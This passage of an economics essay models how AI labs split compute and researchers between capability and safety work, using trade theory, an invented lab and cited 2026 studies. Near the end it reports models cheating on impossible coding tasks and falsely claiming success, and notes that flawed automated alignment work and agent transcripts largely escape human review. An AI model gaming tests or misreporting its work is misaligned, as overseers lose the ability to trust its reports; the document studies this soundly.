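That second loss depends on how many of the released chips customers could use. If they could use 95 percent of the lab's compute, taking compute from research reduces hazard by 0.062 per unit of lost services, compared with 0.084 for taking it from customers. If they could never use more than 45 percent, the figure for research rises to 0.111. The two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. This threshold is the share of compute that customers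 could use after development ends, not a recommended allocation.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the regulator allows three times as much lost service, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so research should also be worthwhile however much compute customers could use. Gan values services by their square root, so each addition is worth less than the one before. If their value levels off faster (a fourth root), the threshold is 240 percent, and if it levels off more slowly (a power of three quarters), the threshold is 43 percent.

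The share of the lab's compute that goes to capability research at the start also matters. If it is above 64 percent, the lab loses less by taking compute from research than from customers, however much compute customers could use. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers, and concludes that the compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's actual research share may have been below 64 percent.

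Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8 percent lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Changing the share over time, with the same total loss to customers, lowers it to 51 percent. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Early safety work protects against nearly all the later risk, and customers lose less because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

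These probabilities depend on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The same example puts the risk at 40 percent under a strict safety regime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the risk to that figure. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The model therefore shows what the forecasters' judgments imply about allocating compute, but gives no independent evidence that those judgments are right. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

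Like Rybczynski's economy, Gan's model has a given stock of compute that competing uses must divide, but it has no researchers. That omission matters in the invented lab, where 200 safety researchers use 800 units of compute. If customers gave up enough compute to raise that to 2,400 units, the lab would need 400 more safety researchers at 4 units each. If it couldn't hire them, it would have to move half its capability researchers to safety or give each safety researcher 12 units. Gan's square root may partly reflect this problem, since chips are less useful when there aren't enough people to run experiments on them.

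The shortage of people would be much worse under a plan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where a lab first puts all its compute into safety research and then resumes development. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. With the fitted productivity, the cheapest plan that meets Gan's limits on risk and delay begins with 7.5 months of safety research. Putting even the invented lab's 16,800 units of research compute into safety would take 4,200 safety researchers, but the lab employs only 1,000 researchers in total.

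### How rivals change the choice

Gan's allocation model has a single lab, which can slow down because the regulator decides how late it may be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models rival firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

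If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

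More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the same critical number, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but they increase the risk when there are more. Whether a compute shock harms safety could therefore depend on how many labs are competing, a condition that has no counterpart in the Rybczynski theorem.

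In both the theorem and this model, two activities share a limited pool. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't distinguish chips from people. In the two-sector model, if compute and researchers grow at the same rate and the relative price stays constant, the split between the two activities doesn't change. Any shift in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model must therefore come from a change in what firms want, not from the two kinds of work using inputs in different proportions. Real labs could face both effects at once, and the effects could work in opposite directions.

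Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also adds rivals, but fixes each lab's safety share at 5 percent and lets labs choose only how much compute to put into capability research. Three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen development to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. If the labs keep racing but must each put 25 percent of compute into safety, the probability falls only to 53.6 percent.

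In this calibration, the speed of the race matters more than safety's share of compute. A lab could keep all its safety researchers while compute grew and still become much more dangerous, because the researchers would have less time. However, Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the comparison with slower development is a result.

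### Capping capability research

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by moving compute out of capability research, and to show that they have done so through audited disclosures. They illustrate this with a company's disclosure before and after such a change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
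| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research with minimal effects on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability compute at 15 percent of total compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to prepare a more lasting policy. A cap on the share can't hold back capability compute for long if total compute keeps growing. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent reduces capability compute by a factor of 4.4, but a lab whose total compute quadruples each year would return to its old amount of capability compute after about 13 months.

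*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal, suggested minimum shares of compute instead, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities. The company would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so it would gain little from using that compute to get ahead of rivals. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a project really was safety research.

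Disclosure matters because a lab may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop advancing at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. Disclosures every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, would shorten the delay. But when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, a shorter delay can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

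All these rules apply to chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, instead describes pacing as moving both "compute and talent" to other work. The two-sector model suggests this difference matters, because people may not follow the compute.

Suppose the invented lab changes its research compute in the same proportions as Dean and Larsen's example, counting their category of research with minimal effects on capabilities as safety research. Capability compute falls from 16,000 units to about 4,850, and safety compute rises from 800 to 2,200. At a fixed 20 units per capability researcher and 4 per safety researcher, that is enough for 242 capability researchers and 550 safety researchers. Safety research gains 350 people, and the lab would need to find something else for the remaining 208 to do, since they have no compute.

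But a capability team that loses some of its chips can also carry on with fewer chips per person. The next table allows for this by using the Cobb-Douglas version of the lab, with several values of the demand elasticity, σD. All 1,000 researchers stay in research and work wherever they add the most value.

| σD | Safety researchers after the cap | Capability researchers after the cap |
|---|---|---|
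| Constant relative price | 716 | 284 |
| 2 | 390 | 610 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 918 |

At a constant relative price, the cap more than triples the number of safety researchers. If σD is 1, no researchers move, and the 800 people on capability teams each have about 6 units of compute instead of 20. If σD is 0.5, safety research loses more than half its people even though it has nearly three times as much compute.

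The cap on compute makes capability work scarce, so the lab values each additional capability project more. It can't add chips to that work, but it can still add people. When compute grows, a low σD keeps researchers in safety work because safety work is then scarcer. Under a cap, a low σD draws them into capability work instead. A lab in a close race might value its remaining capability research so highly that a cap on compute alone could shrink its safety teams.

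The table probably overstates how many people would stay in research. In Dean and Larsen's example, most of the freed compute goes to customers, and the lab would want some of its researchers to build products for them. Those researchers could come from either field.

A cap would also weaken the Rybczynski effect if compute kept growing. With fixed shares, capability teams can't take compute from safety teams, so compute becomes a specific factor, an input tied to one use. If the lab in the first row, which has 716 safety researchers, doubles its compute in every use and the relative price stays constant, the number of safety researchers falls to about 647. In the original lab, which had no cap, 19 percent growth in compute was enough to end safety research. Some researchers still leave safety work under the cap because compute accounts for more of the cost of capability work, so doubling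 the chips raises a researcher's value there by more than in safety work.

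## Whether researchers change fields and how many there are

The Rybczynski theorem assumes that chips and researchers can both move freely between uses, that the number of researchers is fixed, and that all of them have work. A cap ties chips to one use by rule, and training or ownership can also limit where an input is used. A lab can reassign a thousand chips far more easily than it can turn one theorist into a training engineer. If one input can't move, extra compute affects safety research differently than the theorem predicts. If capable people are waiting for jobs, extra compute may not draw anyone away from safety research.

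### When one input can't move

Economists use the specific-factors model, which Ronald Jones and Michael Mussa analysed in the early 1970s, when some inputs cannot move between industries. Deardorff's *Specific Factors Model* describes its usual form, in which two industries each have an input that cannot leave and both employ labour, which moves freely between them. Workers move to the better-paying industry until both pay the same.

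The invented lab fits this model if only capability teams can use the new chips. Take the Cobb-Douglas version, where a researcher at first costs as much as 4 units of compute and teams can adjust how many chips each person has. What a team can pay then depends on its compute per researcher:

Capability pay = 4 × (units per researcher / 20)^(5/6)

Safety pay = 4 × (units per researcher / 4)^(1/2)

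Each exponent is compute's share of the cost of that kind of project. Suppose capability compute doubles from 16,000 to 32,000 units, safety keeps its 800, and the relative price of safety work doesn't change. If nobody moved, capability teams could pay 7.1 and safety teams still only 4. Researchers therefore move from safety to capability, which lowers compute per person in capability and raises it in safety. Pay evens out at about 6.3, when 80 of the 200 safety researchers are left. Each of them has 10 units of compute instead of 4, so safety output falls by 37 percent while headcount falls by 60 percent.

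This result doesn't require safety research to use less compute per person. More chips let capability teams pay more, while safety teams have the same chips as before, so people leave safety whichever field is more compute-intensive. If compute made up nine tenths of the cost of a safety project, safety researchers would start with 36 units of compute each, compared with 20 in capability work, and the Rybczynski theorem would predict that extra compute expands safety research. But if the new chips are tied to capability work, safety research still shrinks, to about 115 people. The missing figure for Anthropic's safety headcount therefore matters much less here than in the theorem, where it determines whether extra compute expands or shrinks safety research.

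The assumption that chips are tied to one kind of research is hard to defend within a single lab, since Anthropic describes its compute as one fungible pool. The assumption is more realistic for the field as a whole. Universities and charities that do safety research don't get more chips when OpenAI signs a contract for a new data centre, but their staff can apply for jobs at OpenAI.

Suppose instead that chips can move freely between the two fields, but 800 researchers can do only capability work and 200 can do only safety work. Total compute doubles to 33,600 units, and the lab puts each chip where it adds most. Doubling the chips per person lowers the value of one more chip by 29 percent in safety research but by only 11 percent in capability research, so most of the new chips go to capability teams. Safety compute rises from 800 units to about 1,014, and safety output rises by about 13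 percent, but safety's share of compute falls from 4.8 to 3.0 percent.

| What can move after compute doubles, at a constant relative price | Safety researchers | Change in safety output | Safety's share of compute | Capability pay compared with safety pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and chips | 0 | −100% | 0% | No safety staff left |
| Researchers only (the new chips are tied to capability work) | 80 | −37% | 2.4% | Equal |
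| Chips only | 200 | +13% | 3.0% | 61% higher |

In most industries, people change jobs faster than machinery changes hands, so trade economists treat the model with mobile labour and fixed capital as the short run. In AI research, chips probably move before people do, and safety teams initially produce more. But a capability researcher can now earn 61 percent more than a safety researcher, and if people can eventually switch, that gap draws them out of safety work. A compute shock could therefore raise safety output at first and lower it later.

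### The resource boom

When a country discovers oil or gas, its manufacturing often declines. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (Corden and Neary, 1982) models it formally, using an economy that produces energy, manufactured goods and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods, while the price of services depends on demand at home.

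Corden and Neary describe two ways an energy boom affects other industries. The resource movement effect occurs because the energy industry can pay more, so it hires workers away from factories and services. The spending effect occurs because the country is richer and spends more on services, which raises their price and draws more workers out of factories. If labour is the only input that can move between industries, manufacturing must shrink. Services may shrink or grow, depending on which effect is stronger.

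Most of their paper concerns better technology in the energy industry, but they also consider foreign capital flowing into it. Like better technology, this capital draws labour into the industry, and it is more similar to new chips that only capability teams can use.

The distinction between manufacturing and services also applies to AI research. Testing a lab's own unreleased model resembles a service because the lab can't get it from outside, while safety research for publication resembles manufacturing. In a boom, publishable research would lose people both to capability work and to in-house testing.

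How much extra the lab spends on testing depends on who receives the income from the new chips. Corden and Neary point out that the spending effect is weaker when foreign owners take their profits out of the country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so part of the income from the extra compute goes to cloud companies, which have less reason to spend it on safety tests.

The result is stranger when manufacturing and services share a pool of capital that the energy industry doesn't use. The boom draws workers from these two sectors, which together form a small economy with less labour and the same amount of capital. By the Rybczynski theorem, the more capital-intensive of the two then grows.

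The same could happen inside safety research. Suppose its 800 units of compute support 100 theorists with 1 unit each and 100 testers with 7 units each. Capability teams then hire 30 people away, while relative prices and the compute needed per person in each role stay fixed. The only split that uses all the remaining people and compute is 65 theorists and 105 testers. Theory loses 35 people, more than the 30 who left safety research, while testing gains 5. Someone who counted only testers would conclude that the boom had helped safety research, even though it had fewer people overall.

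### How readily scientists change subject

Both versions of the specific-factors model are extreme cases. In practice, researchers can change fields, but at some cost. The best estimates of that cost come from medicine. Myers studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. The data covered applicants to these and other NIH schemes, and their publications before and after.

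*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, which is roughly how long the funding lasted.

Myers also used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter. Scientists whose earlier work was further from the topic would have to change more to take part, so Myers could use these decisions to estimate how much funding makes up for a given amount of change. To change 30 percent of their work, scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), also concludes that even small changes of direction take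 substantial funding. It adds that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

Four million dollars is a prohibitive sum in medical research but small compared with Anthropic's compute bill. The money is also for research, not personal pay. A researcher who joins a capability team gets chips to work with as well as a salary, so a compute shock is itself the kind of offer Myers measured.

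*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that scientists were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to their earlier work, and that this closeness mattered more than money. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. This evidence suggests that safety researchers who train large models are the most likely to leave, because capability teams do nearly the same work. The work of researchers who prove theorems about training methods is much less similar.

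Mathematics provides a test of what happens when conditions in one field suddenly change. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, about a third of them to the United States. They were concentrated in certain fields. Differential equations, for instance, had made up nearly 18 percent of Soviet papers but only about 5 percent of American ones. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) examined whether Americans who had started their careers in the ten most common Soviet fields left those fields.

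These mathematicians did change fields, though slowly. The share of their later papers outside the ten fields rose from 30 to 35 percent before the influx to about half by 2005. After adjusting for differences between individuals and years, the influx was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points relative to Americans who had started in other fields. Mathematicians elsewhere in the world also drifted away from the same ten fields, so Borjas and Doran estimate that the influx itself accounts for only about 7.5 of those points.

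For mathematicians who had begun in a Soviet-style field, the average gap before a first paper outside those fields rose from 2.3 years before the influx to 5.1 years after it. Borjas and Doran suggest that retraining may have delayed the paper, or that mathematicians whose work had stalled may have been the ones who moved. Either way, five years is a very long time in AI, because compute that quadruples each year grows about a thousandfold in that time.

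New mathematicians, who had no old field to leave, adjusted more easily. The share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was in one of the ten fields fell from about 33 percent in 1989 to 22 percent in 2007. The most prolific established mathematicians rarely changed fields, probably because they gained most from having Soviet colleagues nearby.

The Soviet influx pushed people out of a field by filling it with competitors, whereas a compute shock would draw people into a field by making them more productive there. The rise of neural networks in machine learning was more like a compute shock. Neural networks had seemed impractical partly because they needed so much computing power, until graphics chips supplied it. From 2013 on, work on them displaced much of the statistical research that had filled the leading conferences.

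Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two of those conferences in the decade before. For each year, they scored the similarity of a researcher's new papers to the earlier ones from 0 to 100. After the shift, papers that were 10 points more similar to the author's past work ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. Previously successful researchers and those in long-standing teams adapted more slowly.

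Researchers who keep to one subject rank only slightly lower in citations, and Bao and Li's full model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in citation rank. These researchers also published more papers at the two conferences. But the similarity of researchers' work from year to year was generally low, which suggests that machine-learning researchers change topic fairly often. They are probably more mobile than mathematicians or medical scientists, and a move from safety to capability work may not require learning a new method.

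### More money for the same people

The other half of the assumption is about the total number of researchers. If that number is nearly fixed, extra demand for research raises pay. Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, using survey data on the wages of American scientists and engineers. Most research spending is on salaries, and the number of people who can do the work responds little to pay. When the government spent more on research, a significant fraction of the increase went to higher wages. Estimates that overlook this may exaggerate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

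Goolsbee finds that much of the money bought no additional research effort, but not that pay rose more than effort did. The result still supports the theorem's assumption of a fixed workforce, at least for a few years. It also shows how one employer's spending can hurt another. Wages rose even at firms that received no government money, so they could afford less research. The charity with a fixed grant in the earlier example has the same problem.

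The pattern of raises fits the assumption of free movement less well. Postrel reports in *rerouting the pork barrel* that government spending raised pay for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was useful for defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no increase from it. If engineers could have switched specialisms easily, civil engineers would have moved into defence work until pay rose for everyone. The pay gap resembles the one in the lab whose researchers can't switch fields.

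Growing a research field slowly costs less because the workforce has time to catch up. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when the NIH's budget doubled over five years, the number of biomedical papers from American labs kept rising steadily but did not accelerate rapidly. The article acknowledges that a slower increase might not have produced more papers, though it says the data suggest it would have. AI compute has been doubling in months, much faster than the NIH's budget did.

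### The queue outside

The number of people in AI safety doesn't appear to be fixed in 2026. Newcomers usually enter the field through a research fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. These programmes were due to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accepted fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If all of them had been that selective, they would have received more than 65,000 applications, although one person can send several.

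Such a queue might make the worry about compute irrelevant. Corden and Neary show that if a country has unemployed workers because wages can't fall, a booming industry hires them and takes nobody from the factories. Similarly, capability teams could hire applicants who fail to get into safety research, and safety teams would keep their staff.

However, a lab could not necessarily put the rejected applicants to work. MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior can guide only so many people before quality drops, so organisations with money to hire held back and looked for people who needed almost no supervision. These are interviewees' impressions, not counts of vacancies, and MATS has a stake in training newcomers,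 but its account explains how a field can reject most applicants and still be short of staff.

The invented lab shows why the queue may make no difference. Suppose its 1,000 researchers work in teams of five, each with one senior and four juniors. It can hire any number of juniors but has only 200 seniors. A capability team uses 100 units of compute and a safety team uses 20, so:

Seniors: capability teams + safety teams = 200

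Compute: 100 × capability teams + 20 × safety teams = 16,800

The lab runs 160 capability teams and 40 safety teams, the same split as before. With 10 percent more compute, it runs 181 capability teams and 19 safety teams, which again means 905 people in capabilities and 95 in safety. An unlimited supply of juniors doesn't change this split, because they can't work without a senior. The theorem then applies to seniors, and the relevant factor intensity is compute per senior researcher.

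Each senior researcher who leaves a safety team takes four junior places with them, so when 21 seniors move to capability research, safety loses 84 junior places. Some of the juniors may follow the seniors. The rest join the queue of unplaced applicants, where they look like a surplus of safety researchers even though safety research is shrinking. The number of unplaced applicants is therefore a poor guide to whether the field has people to spare.

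Senior safety researchers may be the least likely to leave the field, if they resemble established mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, who changed subject least. That would protect safety research in the short run. In the long run, the supply of senior researchers depends on which juniors get trained, and in mathematics newcomers adjusted most.

Not every organisation is short of supervisors. MATS Research found that some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. Such an organisation comes close to Rybczynski's economy because management has fixed the size of its workforce. MATS also distinguishes research jobs at the leading labs from jobs that build safety measures into finished models. Labs fill most of the latter with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Moving between safety and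 other work can be easy for these engineers, so the assumption of free movement seems reasonable for them.

If researchers do move easily, the field a newcomer trained for matters little. Suppose 400 safety-trained researchers join the lab from the earlier example, where capability compute has doubled but safety compute has not. Safety research would have 80 people without them and about 135 with them, a gain of 55. The other 345 go to capability research, because its teams can offer higher pay until they have hired that many. Keeping all 200 safety researchers would take 800 newcomers, enough to double the capability staff. Whether safety fellowships enlarge safety research or mostly supply capability teams therefore depends on how many of their graduates would turn down a higher-paid capability job.

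### Staying for reasons other than pay

Many graduates of AI safety programmes seem to turn down higher pay in other fields. MATS reports that about 80 percent of people who took part in its fellowship before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If they could move freely and had no preference between fields, a much smaller share would have stayed. But the programme is selective, and its graduates may do better than those of other fellowships. Some also found safety jobs at leading labs, where they may have given up little or no pay.

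Employers strengthen this attachment by hiring for it. MATS Research reports that labs will consider outside candidates for safety research if they have particular expertise or a strong commitment to the mission. A team that hires committed people will be harder to poach from than a random group of machine-learning researchers. The scientists in Myers's study also passed up money to stay close to their subject, but we can't tell from their choices whether they loved the subject or wanted to avoid retraining.

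Suppose that compute doubles, chips move freely between the two fields, the relative price of safety work stays constant, and every safety researcher is loyal enough to require a raise before switching to capability work. Nobody leaves if they all require at least 61 percent more pay, about half leave if 50 percent is enough, and all of them leave if 41 percent is enough. The range is narrow because departures do little to close the pay gap. When researchers leave safety work, chips move with them, so capability teams can go on paying almost as much as before.

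Researchers differ in how large a raise they would want before changing fields. If those raises are spread evenly between nothing and 100 percent, half of the 200 safety researchers leave after compute doubles, rather than all of them as the theorem predicts. Those who remain turn down about 50 percent more pay. But if compute continues to quadruple each year and the lab hires nobody, the pay gap reaches 100 percent after ten or eleven months, and the last safety researcher leaves. If the researchers had no attachment to the work, the last one would leave after six weeks.

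## When compute does researchers' work

In the invented lab, extra chips draw people out of safety research because capability teams want more researchers and the lab has only 1,000. AI agents that do research weaken this argument. They run on chips, so a lab that gets more compute can use some of it to add research labour. In the fixed-price model, the number of researchers had to grow about 84 percent as fast as compute to keep safety research from shrinking. Once agents do research, that condition applies to effective research labour, which is human research time plus the work of AI agents that can replace it. A lab could then meet the condition without hiring anyone.

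### From assistants to substitutes

In the mildest case, an AI agent only assists researchers. Suppose it makes everyone in the lab 10 percent more productive and uses half a unit of compute per person. The lab then has the effective labour of 1,100 researchers. If its compute also grows by 10 percent, to 18,480 units, the assistants use 500 and leave 17,980 for experiments. At a constant relative price, the lab runs 849 capability projects and 251 safety projects, compared with 905 and 95 for the same compute without assistants. Safety research gains 28 people, reaching 228, instead of losing 105. It grows because it relies more on labour than capability research does, and effective labour rises by 10 percent while compute for experiments rises by only 7 percent.

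A more capable agent might write a project's code and run its experiments, which take half of a researcher's time, while people still choose the questions and judge the results. If an agent needs 5 units of compute to do one researcher's work on a project, doing half of it takes 2.5 units. A capability project then needs half a researcher and 22.5 units, and a safety project needs half a researcher and 6.5 units. The table shows what happens when the lab's compute doubles to 33,600 units, with no hiring and a constant relative price.

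| Where agents do half the research work | Capability projects | Safety projects | People in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither field | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both fields | 1,288 | 712 | 356 |
| Capability research only | 1,444 | 278 | 278 |
| Safety research only | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Automating only capability research is better for safety research than one might expect, because it frees people, some of whom are worth more in safety work. Automating only safety research isn't enough to keep researchers in it. With this many chips, human time is the only scarce input, and a researcher can run either one capability project worth 30 or two half-automated safety projects worth 28 together.

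Partial automation therefore delays the theorem's result but does not prevent it. In the two middle rows, safety research ends when compute reaches 45,000 units. At fourfold annual growth, compute reaches that level in about eight and a half months instead of six weeks.

The work that people still do also limits how much agents can speed up research. If agents do half the work instantly, research can go at most twice as fast, and if they do 90 percent, at most ten times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human code review had become the constraint. People can also check only a small part of what agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and about 50 go to a human reviewer.

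When agents did half the work in both fields, a researcher's pay rose from the rent on 10 units of compute to the rent on 15, because each person could run two projects. If an agent can do all of a researcher's work with the same 5 units, pay falls to the rent on 5 units, because no lab would pay a person more than an equivalent agent costs. Pay falls further if agents become more efficient or chips become cheaper.

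The lab now has, in effect, one input, compute. A capability project needs the equivalent of 25 units and a safety project 9, whether researchers or compute does the work. If the lab gets 1,680 more units, it can run 67 more capability projects, 187 more safety projects, or some of each, without closing any existing project. If it keeps its old mix of four capability projects to one safety project, it runs 862 capability projects and 215 safety projects. A shortage of researchers would not explain a cut in safety research at this stage.

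Factor intensity still affects what each kind of research costs. A safety project used to cost 47 percent as much as a capability project and now costs 36 percent as much, because labour was a larger part of its cost. But how many of each the lab runs also depends on how much it values them. If it kept valuing a safety project at 14 and a capability project at 30, however many it had, it would move everything into safety research, which now returns more per unit of compute. A real lab would start to value further safety projects less long before it had moved everything.

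Staff counts also no longer show how much safety work gets done. All 200 safety researchers could move to capability teams without changing safety output if agents took over their projects.

Researchers' pay suggests that labs had not reached this stage in 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) estimate in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that running an agent on alignment research costs roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. They paid human researchers $150 an hour. If the agent could do the whole job, few labs would keep paying people that much.

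### How much research agents do in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90 percent of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none was fully autonomous. Most of Anthropic's research therefore resembles the stage at which agents replace some tasks.

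Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 model-development tasks found in its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

Claude models judged how much of the work Claude had done, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result. The sample could also miss work that leaves no written trace, such as deciding which problem matters, and people probably still do most of that. But if Anthropic used the same method in February, the earlier figure had the same weaknesses, so they can't easily explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent.

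The 12 percent figure is harder to use because reports disagree about what it measures. If EconoTimes is right that it is AI-driven research's share of Anthropic's research compute, agents led about a quarter of the work with about an eighth of the compute. Each piece of work they led would then have used, on average, less than half as much compute as the rest. The comparison is rough, since the two figures cover different periods and may define AI-led research differently.

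On the other reading, 12 percent is safety's share of the compute in AI-driven research, twice its share overall. Safety research would then devote about twice as large a share of its compute to AI-driven projects as capability research does.

EconoTimes's account gets some support from its report that Anthropic gave two examples of how compute measurements might be used: reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. A 6 percent safety share and a 12 percent agent share are the measurements those policies would need. This isn't conclusive, but it makes the 12 percent figure weak evidence that safety research is ahead in automation.

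Agents also appear to add a lot of effective labour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, without which progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

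The central estimate is very uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still, if the central estimate is anywhere near right, Anthropic is no longer a case of compute rising while research labour stays fixed.

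*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Separating AI research from compute growth makes sense while people do most of the research, but it gets harder as agents take over, because a lab adds agents by giving them compute.

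### Whether capability research is easier to automate

METR's estimate is about capability. A similar estimate for safety research would need a score that reliably rises as models get safer. No such score exists, which is the main reason to expect capability research to be automated first.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this argument. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. A capability team can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and try again. An alignment team wants to know whether a model would do something harmful once deployed, but it can't safely deploy the model to find out. It has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much they reveal.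 People get some of these judgements systematically wrong, so training an agent to win their approval can teach it to make errors they don't notice.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to catch in agents' work than in people's. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others, some of which may not resemble human mistakes. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Someone who treats them as independent will be too confident that a model is safe, even if each study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

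Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. Coding tests catch this easily, but a flawed argument that a model is honest might pass review, and the lab would then count the project as safety output even though it made nothing safer.

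On this view, agents add more effective labour to capability research than to safety research. Safety research can still gain people. In the table above, when only capability research was automated, safety research had 278 people after compute doubled, up from 200. But they completed 278 projects, compared with 712 when agents helped in both fields, and capability output grew by 80 percent. The danger in this case is that safety research falls behind capability research even without losing staff.

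Labs partly choose which research gets automated first. They decide which tasks to train their agents on, how many agents to run on each problem, and how much to spend on building good tests, such as the existing benchmarks for deception. Reserving compute for safety agents or limiting capability agents would change which field gets ahead. Fields with easily scored results may also lose their advantage if models learn to judge research well without a simple score, as good human researchers do.

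The reply is convincing for problems that already have a decent test, since a lab can speed up work on those by running more agents. It is weaker for fuzzy problems, where extra agents may produce results faster than anyone can assess them. A lab could respond by spending more on checking methods, but Bowkis and colleagues say that progress on training agents for such tasks has been minimal. A lab under pressure from rivals may also give its agents to capability teams even when they would be equally useful in safety.

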